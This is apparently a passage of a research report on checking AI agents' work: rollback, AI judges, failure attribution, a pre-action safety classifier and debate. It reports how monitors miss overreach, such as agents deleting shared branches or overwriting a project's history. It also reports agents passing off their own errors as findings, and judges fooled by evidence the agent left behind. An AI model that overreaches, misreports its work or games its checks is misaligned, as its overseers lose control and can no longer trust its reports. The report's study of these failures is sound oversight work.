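| Delay | Emails wait in an outbox for an hour | Everything is slower, and the hour is wasted if nothing checks the emails |
| Backup | The agent saves the customer database before editing it | Copies take up storage, and restoring one can erase later work |

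None of these methods finds mistakes by itself. Suppose again that 40 of the 412 customers pay a flat fee and aren't owed anything. A first batch of 20 customers drawn at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 40. But people seldom complain about receiving too much money, so somebody still has to compare the first batch with the contracts.

A spending limit only caps the loss. If each refund were €36.67, the 412 refunds would come to about €15,100 and take four days under the limit. A company that discovered the mistake after one day would have lost at most €5,000. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) suggests a budget approved in advance for actions whose harm a company can repair at a known cost, so that the agent doesn't have to ask for approval each time.

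*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a sandbox with a delay. The agent changes files in a copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks all the changes and messages together, then either carries them all out or discards them all. This helps with harmful combinations of steps like those in the billing task. For example, if an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues, the system can trace the message back to the key before sending the message.

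The system stopped all 45 risky tasks in the test before they had any lasting effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the gaps in those defences, so the comparison doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice. When a reviewer approved every risky step, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) applies a similar delay to an agent that books a holiday. The agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It sends the confirmation email only after all the reservations have succeeded. In a test of such holds, all 500 valid messages went out and none of the 500 invalid ones did. The delay works only if somebody has correctly marked the email tool as irreversible. It also doesn't work when the agent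 needs the recipient's answer before it can continue.

### How well undo works

An agent often has to prepare to undo an action before taking it. A command to delete a database, for example, doesn't record what the database contained. So in *CoAgent* (2026), before making a change, each tool saves what it will need to reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier systems for letting people examine the rollback only after the agent has acted.

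Restoring a backup can erase work done since the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had added made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone had since put in the table.

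Whether someone can undo an action may depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

Developers' ordinary tools can also fail to undo all of the damage. Chen and colleagues compared their system with Git, which programmers use to track changes to files. Git's restore command typically left 73 differences, because it ignores files Git isn't tracking. Their system left none and discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds.

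Undo also needs to cover the agent's memory, or context. If a company restores only the files, the agent may carry on as if its deleted work still existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use. Saving the context takes more storage as the context grows, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). When several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's actions may also require changing the others' work.

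Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. Suppose the bank pays a refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by running each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed normally. Agents that simply retried produced duplicates, such as double payments, in 53.3% of trials.

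The usual remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. On the three tasks where the service supported such labels, agents that used them recovered in every trial where they had succeeded in the normal run. On five tasks where the service ignored the labels and had no other protection, every trial produced a duplicate. The main experiment used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between success in normal runs and success in recovery with two commercial models.

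Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 worked on retail tasks. With their system, which retries calls and reverses unfinished work, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover changes. Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53%, while the other methods reached at most 7%. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, and real tools should fail far less often.

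Few other measurements exist. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it took.

### Messages and secrets

Deleting a sent email from a company's own server doesn't make the recipient forget its contents. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Replacing a leaked password prevents its further use, but an intruder keeps whatever they have already copied. A customer's leaked medical history can't be replaced at all. Software can at most make these limits clear, as the undo screen in *Task-State Governance* (2026) does by marking the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't assume everything is back to normal.

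Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are uncertain, because one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to reverse than the label said.

An agent can leak data even when it appears to be only reading. When it opens a web page, the address it requests can carry a customer's details to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that accounts for this risk. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

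In replays of recorded runs, the gate would have stopped the agent to ask for approval in all 29 successful attacks where the harmful call could be identified. A simpler gate that asks before every change would have done so in 18. The stricter gate would have stopped the agent in the other 11 because it treats web pages as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler gate. But either gate would interrupt someone about 1.6 times per harmless run, and the protection depends on how carefully that person reads each request.

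## Can another AI model do the checking?

An AI judge, a language model used as a checker, can read the trace and assess things a policy gate can't, such as whether an email promises compensation or whether a hotel is the one the customer wanted. The best judges now agree with people on whether a web task succeeded about as often as people agree with each other. They are much worse at finding the step where a failed run went wrong, and a judge that only reads the trace can't check what the trace leaves out.

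### How a judge reads a long trace

An agent that shops or books on the web may take hundreds of steps, each with a screenshot. A judge that gets all the screenshots at once has to find the few that matter, and one that gets only the last few may miss an error in the middle. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge designed to avoid both problems, the Universal Verifier. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic ones are unavailable. The judge works roughly as follows:

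1. It writes a list of criteria from the request alone, each worth a number of points. The criterion about ordinary blueberries is conditional and counts only if the shop has no organic ones.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and selects the most relevant ones for each.
3. It examines the selected screenshots, drops conditional criteria that turned out not to apply, and scores the rest. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's own account, the screenshot counts.
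4. It searches the trace for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket.
5. It gives a process score, which is the share of available points the agent earned, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

The criteria should be written before the scoring starts, because a model that does both at once tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. Models also add requirements the user never stated, which penalises agents for doing only what the user asked. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement in agreement with people to better criteria. Side effects need a separate search because nobody can list in advance every unwanted thing an agent might do.

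The process and outcome verdicts differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. If the agent finds the right blueberries but can't buy them because the shop requires a login it doesn't have, it can earn full marks for process but fail on outcome. An agent that gives up after one failed search fails on outcome and also loses points for process.

### Agreement with people

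The simplest measure of a judge is how often it agrees with people, but this flatters a judge when most runs have the same result. In one of the two test sets for the Universal Verifier, the reported error rates imply that only about one run in six succeeded. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people about 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

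Here p₀ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if the judge and the people each kept their own pass rate but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In that test set the judge agreed with people on 88% of runs, compared with about 71% expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.17/0.29, or a little under 0.6 (the paper reports 0.58).

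The table compares the judge's outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The first figure in each pair is for a set of 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, and the second is for a set of 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

| Judge | Model | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 0.31, 0.13 |
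| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% | 0.43, 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 0.44, 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 0.33, 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 0.64, 0.58 |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to their judge's design, not to the newer model. The table supports this for kappa, but much of the drop in false accepts came from the model. On the first set, switching to GPT-5.2 alone cut WebVoyager's false accept rate from 45% to 10%. The second set is the fairer test of the new judge because the judge's designers used the first set to develop it.

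A judge can have a low false-accept rate and still be wrong in many of its passes. On the second set, the judge accepted only 8% of the failed runs, but failed runs were so common that they made up more than a third of its passes, roughly 7 compared with 12 successful runs. The judge also rejected almost a third of the successful runs, and someone would have to review the rejections to find them.

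Agreement on process was lower, with a kappa of 0.59 on the first set and 0.43 on the second. Process is harder to score because the judge has to decide how much credit partial work deserves and whether an obstacle was the agent's fault. Pairs of human annotators on the second set also agreed less on process (kappa of 0.36 to 0.45) than on outcome (0.53 to 0.57), so the judge did about as well as another annotator would have. Agreement was probably higher because these annotators used the judge's own list of criteria, though they didn't see its scores.

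After reading the judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures the annotators had missed, but some annotators may have deferred to the judge.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A model can judge an outcome by comparing the final state with the request, but to find the faulty step, it must work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive mistake as the earliest one where correcting it, and continuing correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures of multi-agent systems in this way, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. On the resulting benchmark, Who&When,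 language models correctly named the responsible agent at most 53.5% of the time and the faulty step at most 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 33 of the benchmark's 63 short traces (52.4%), which average 9 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long traces, which average 29 steps, finding the right step in 11 of 28 (39.3%). The ranking of the models could easily change with a larger sample. Naming the right agent was again easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.1% of the long traces.

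Results also vary with the data. *ReCast* (2026), a system trained to find faulty steps, scored 45.4% on the short Who&When traces and 33.3% on the long ones, but 84.1% on another benchmark.

Some high accuracy figures include near misses. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, report up to 77.8% for their tool AgentScope on the short traces, but they count any answer within three steps of the right one as correct. In a nine-step trace, always naming the fifth step would meet that standard for every fault from step 2 to step 8. With the same model, AgentScope named the exact step in at most 31.8% of cases. On the long traces, *FALAT* (2026) reached 29.1% for exact answers and up to 53.4% for answers within five steps.

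Even the exact step where an agent failed can be easy to guess. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading any of the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the labels mark the step where it gave up as the faulty one. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. A score for finding faulty steps therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of such a rule.

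People can also reasonably disagree about which step was at fault. In the billing example, the agent put 40 customers with a flat fee on the refund list. Suppose a second agent had to compare the list with the contracts and missed the error. Under the definition behind Who&When, the fault is the query that produced the list. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would place the fault at the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. AgentScope picks whichever fault best explains the bad result. Bi and colleagues reviewed its supposed errors with GPT-5.1 and found that many were later steps in the same chain of mistakes. Any of these answers could be useful to an engineer who wants to repair the system.

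Better records make the judge more accurate. The Who&When traces contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. On a new benchmark of 220 failures, Chen and colleagues found that adding this information and a description of the system raised accuracy from 17% to 30% in identifying the step at fault and from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. In all these tests, the judge knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, which companies usually don't have, step accuracy with reruns fell to 28%.

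### Judges that gather their own evidence

A passive judge has only the trace, which can be too little to determine even whether a run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif had a mid-sized open model judge customer-service runs whose success depended on the final state of a database. The model called 99% of the runs failures, and its probability estimates separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. The researchers tried only one prompt, and a stronger model or better instructions might improve the results, but the judge still wouldn't have access to the database.

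*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a second model, called a probe, that can operate the computer after the agent has finished. The judge lists what must be true for the task to have succeeded, and marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any condition is unresolved, the probe checks the computer, at most twice. In one task, the agent had to switch off a setting in a presentation program, and no screenshot showed whether it had. The judge told the probe which menu contained the setting, and the probe confirmed the result in two steps. When another judge named the setting but not the menu, the probe failed to find it in nine steps.

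On 414 desktop runs, the same judge agreed with the benchmark's own scripts 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% with it. Training the judge in what to look for also helped. Averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks, a small trained model reached 74.1%, while the much larger GPT-5.4 reached 68.7% with the same kind of probe and a few worked examples. On web tasks alone, the trained judge reached only 62.8%. Some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the scripts, which the earlier review of OSWorld-Verified showed are sometimes wrong.

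In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and have several AI models write and run checks. One model derives the requirements from the original task without seeing the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't lower the standard by redefining the goal as "the tests pass". Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. Ordinary code then computes the verdict from the saved evidence, and never counts a requirement as met if the models couldn't check it.

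They tested this on tasks in a computer terminal, with five recorded runs per task. The system had to rank the runs in 36 tasks where some had passed the benchmark and others had failed. It ranked a passing run first in 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only read the transcripts. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a task counts as solved if any of the runs tied for first place passed, and the new system produces more ties because it has only a handful of possible verdicts, while the judge gives finely graded scores.

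The gathered evidence can also reveal faults that a benchmark's tests miss. One task was to write a fast function that finds a particular number and vector for a given matrix, where the vector had to satisfy a stated equation. One solution received full marks after the benchmark's tests ran it on ordinary random matrices. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different sizes, for which the equation failed. Anyone can rerun that example without having to trust the judge's opinion.

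When Sun and colleagues attached the verifier to a working agent, the agent solved 73 of 87 terminal tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. The agent also got extra attempts when its work failed a check, and the researchers did not compare it with a plain agent given the same amount of computing. The gain therefore may not come entirely from the quality of the verifier's verdicts.

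### Limiting false alarms

A judge can score a run after each step, letting a company stop a failing run before it wastes more time or does more damage. But each score adds another chance of a false alarm, which would stop a run that would have succeeded. If each step in a 20-step run independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of good runs would trigger at least one.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit the risk for the whole run, however many steps it has. Their method can use the scores of any judge, and needs a set of past runs whose results are known:

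1. On one part of the past runs, a simple statistical model learns to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio is the alarm value, and it changes as new scores arrive.
2. For each successful run in the other part, the method records the highest alarm value that the run reached at any step.
3. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that few successful runs would ever exceed it.

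A successful run causes a false alarm only if its highest value exceeds the threshold, so the number of steps no longer matters. To keep false alarms below 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a rate of at most 9% with 99% confidence. This takes at least 49 successful runs, and with exactly 49 the threshold is the highest value any of them reached. If more than 9% of all successful runs exceeded that threshold, the chance of drawing 49 that all stayed within it would be less than 0.91^49, which is just under 1%.

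In one test on questions that require facts from several documents, with the limit set at 40%, the method stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Acting directly on the judge's scores stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones. On mathematics problems, stopping runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

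The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the past ones. It may no longer hold after the company changes its agent or gives it different tasks, or when an attacker writes text to influence the scores. It also covers only false alarms, so a judge whose scores were random could satisfy it but would catch few failures.

### Screening a step before it runs

A deletion or a payment has to be checked before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, that replaces many of the approval prompts in the company's coding agent. Read-only steps and edits to files inside the project go ahead without this check. The judge screens all other steps, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

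Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve something with a claim like "the user implicitly agreed to this earlier", and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. With this limited view, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic showed the classifier everything, it did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

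The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example by switching off logging), running code from unknown sources, and bypassing reviews or changing shared resources. None is an absolute ban, because users can edit the rules and the classifier also takes into account exceptions and what the user has authorised. It interprets authorisation narrowly. For example, when one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The classifier is supposed to block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

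Screening has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block the step, the model reviews the same information in the second stage and reasons before deciding. After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the run.

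The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, 100 screened calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one needless refusal, which usually only means the agent has to try again. The classifier let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only cases that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

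In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Adjusting the instructions hasn't solved the problem without unacceptable drawbacks. Anthropic therefore doesn't recommend the mode as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

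### When judge and agent make the same mistake

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a model checking an agent's work may find a mistake convincing for the same reason the agent made it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of over 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models guessing at random among them would match 33% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors.

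A second judge is less useful when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two judges passes 10% of an agent's wrong steps. If their misses are independent, only 1% of wrong steps get past both. If the second judge instead misses half of the wrong steps that the first one misses, 5% get past both. Comparing the judges' answers doesn't reveal these shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when several models make an error consistently, there is no disagreement to detect.

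The usual suggestion is to have a different model check the work. Song tested this on 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, we also can't tell from this experiment whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

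Other measurements give differing results. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. How close this is to independence depends on how often the judges err. If two judges are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and both are wrong on 16% of the cases that either gets wrong, they share about three errors, whereas independent judges would share about one.

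*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for grading, and found that both tended to make errors in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one grading model, even when they had more time to reason. Some of these "errors" may be cases where the human graders disagreed, or where they followed unwritten conventions, which using a different model can't correct for.

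A verifier can help by producing new evidence, even when it uses the same model as the agent. Sun and colleagues used one model for both in their tests. On one mathematics problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by about 10^−15, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier proved by algebra that the answer was wrong, and the agent then corrected it.

But the evidence has to come from a source the agent couldn't have influenced. In two of the six terminal tasks where the verifier ranked the runs wrongly, it approved a failed run by checking it against files the agent had left behind. A judge that compared the billing agent's refunds with the agent's own list of customers would make the same mistake.

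## How can research, advice and other open-ended work be checked?

A program can check most of the quotations, figures and calculations in a report, but not whether the agent read the right studies, gave each the right weight or answered the question that mattered. Those choices often decide the conclusion. They are easier to judge if the agent records what it left out and a second model generates objections to the result, but someone who knows the subject must still judge them.

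### Why this work is costly to check

Suppose a city asks an agent whether to put air filters in its school classrooms. The agent searches the literature, reads several dozen studies and recommends the filters because they reduce sick days. (The studies and figures in this example are invented.)

The readers may disagree about what a good report should contain. The finance office wants to know whether the filters save more than they cost, while parents may care more about asthma than attendance. A report can satisfy one group and be useless to the other. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as their example of a task that is hard to verify. They say such tasks need either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

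Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A reader can catch a false quotation by looking it up, but nothing in the text shows that the agent never found a study, or found it and left it out. A reader who doesn't know the field has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

It may take years to see whether a recommendation works. If the city buys the filters, it will need several winters to see whether sick days fall, and a mild flu season could produce the same fall. Advice that comes with a probability is also hard to score. If an agent gives a plan a 70% chance of success and the plan fails, the estimate may still have been right. Suppose plans it rates at 70% succeed only 60% of the time. The ten-point shortfall would exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after a client had seen the results of about 84 such plans, and few people make that many decisions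 about their pension.

### Splitting the work until each part has a check

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a part is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test, can check each piece. The delegator may draft several ways of splitting the task, compare their likely cost, duration and chance of success, and reserve some pieces for people.

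Applied to the report on air filters, the rule might produce these parts:

| Part | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the report covers every item in the request | Whether sick days are the right thing to measure |
| Search | Whether the agent ran the searches it lists | Whether it used the right terms and databases |
| Selection | Whether each study meets written limits on date and size | Whether those limits are sensible |
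| Quotations | Whether the words match the source | Whether they represent the study fairly |
| Figures | Whether they match the source's tables | Whether two studies measured the same thing |
| Calculations | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the studies belong in one average |
| Recommendation | Whether the result passes a threshold set in advance | Whether the threshold is right, and what else matters |

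The checks in the middle column are easy to run and remove a lot of tedious work. A person who no longer has to look up 120 quotations can spend that time on the right-hand column. However, splitting the work also takes effort. Tomašev and colleagues expect that short, predictable tasks with little at stake will fall below a "complexity floor", where negotiating and verifying would take more effort than the task is worth.

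Some parts of a task stay subjective no matter how finely the delegator splits them. "Weigh the evidence" can become "score each study for quality" and "combine the scores", but someone still has to choose the scoring scheme. A delegator who insists on a check for every part may also replace what the city wants with something easier to count. For example, a requirement for at least 20 studies from the past ten years is easy to enforce, but an agent can meet it with 20 poor studies.

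A second search can give a rough estimate of how many studies the first one missed. Suppose the agent found 40 relevant studies, and another agent, given only the question, finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first list. The first search therefore caught 80% of the second one's studies. If it caught the same share of all relevant studies, there are about 50 in total (40/0.8). The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that run on the same model and use the same search engine will tend to miss the same studies, so the true total is probably higher.

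### When every part is right and the conclusion is wrong

Suppose the filters pay for themselves if sick days fall by at least 10%. The report cites four studies that found falls of 12%, 9%, 15% and 8%. Every figure matches its source, and the average is 11%, so the agent recommends buying them.

The four studies covered 100, 300, 60 and 1,540 pupils. Weighted by number of pupils, their average is 8.6%, and the filters are no longer worth their cost. The agent also left out six studies, which found changes of 0, 1, −2, 2, −1 and 0%. The simple average of all ten is 4.4%. A program can confirm all three averages, but it can't determine which one the city should act on. There may be good reasons to exclude the six studies, for example if the schools in them never switched the filters on, but someone has to read the studies to find out.

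A real agent made a similar mistake in one of Epoch AI's tests, in which Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. The agent set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that compared the 22% with the experiment's records would have found the figure correct. Spotting the error in the explanation takes someone who asks why so many answers are empty.

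An outside measurement can sometimes test a conclusion without anyone following the reasoning. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch test in which agents tried to discover a new technique for training AI models. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result gave 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise", but Epoch could check the result because the improvement is a number and the human result already existed. These early results use only one human technique for comparison. The method also needs a reference answer, which a city that wants advice on air filters doesn't have.

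### Critiques and debate

A second model can read a report and write a critique that lists possible problems. This helps the person judging the report when the objections are specific. If one objection is that the report omits a trial in 30 schools that found no effect, the judge can open the trial and check. An objection that the report "gives too much weight to small studies" is nearly as hard to assess as the report itself.

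In an early OpenAI experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Summaries are easier to check than research because the judge can compare them with one fairly short source. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which studies papers produced by AI agents, concludes that one AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own. A separate review that also considered the artifacts behind the papers exposed three kinds of failure. A critic that reads only the finished report can't see a failed experiment the report leaves out.

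The critic may also favour work like its own. In Epoch's November 2026 tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a city asked a model to compare a report the model had written with one by an expert, this bias alone could lead to the wrong answer.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and reply to each other, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose when the debaters are equally able. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.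 When weaker language models judged, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Those questions had answers in a text that both debaters had read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. People judged the claims after either a debate between two models or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall, by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and by less for sceptical ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because a single adviser that argues for a false claim faces no opposition.

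Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Confirmation Bias*. Their judges knew, as users of a good agent do, that the model was usually but not always right. None of the simple methods they tested had an overall advantage. In one experiment, showing judges arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched the question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more positive experiments and concluded that the judges in them had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

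A method can help a judge catch wrong answers without improving overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90 times in 100. If hearing both sides leads the judge to catch three of the ten wrong answers but also to reject three right ones, accuracy stays at 90%. The method is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

For the city, the best use of debate may be to find omissions. A model arguing against the filters would do best to cite the six studies the report left out, and an official could then read six studies instead of fifty. This works only if the model finds them. Debate also can't settle whether the city should care more about asthma or about money, though it can show the council that the report already assumes an answer.

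### A test on one organisation's own work

Epoch tried to measure open-ended work by writing down what it expects of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, had its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt without help.

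In the November round, people again graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Neither met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

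Epoch's marking scheme is also a form of decomposition, and a score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work was done. In the October round, Hong and colleagues suspected that the models earned many of their points on the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A report that gets every table right but misses the main finding might score well and still be worthless to the person who asked for it.

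Epoch also set the standard itself, used only a small number of tasks, and gave the models no chance to respond to comments, which a new employee would have. But the study gives some idea of how work shifts from people to AI. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

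Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast when they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Researchers can check a study's design against well-known standards, such as whether it has a suitable comparison group. They have no such standards for whether a question is worth asking, so a low score for the models' questions may partly reflect the graders' taste.

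### More ideas than anyone can test

An experiment is the only good check on many scientific claims. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall writes that someone can check a proof against formal rules, but checking a predicted protein function requires building the protein in a laboratory and testing it in a living system. Robots can run some chemistry experiments, but work with animals is much harder to automate.

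*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey records what the scientists believe and doesn't show that AI caused the backlog.

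Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves, which averaged just under seven hours a week. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. This figure is a poor measure of how much they check, because it leaves out checks made outside the chat, such as rerunning a calculation, and includes requests that aren't checks, such as asking for a shorter paragraph.

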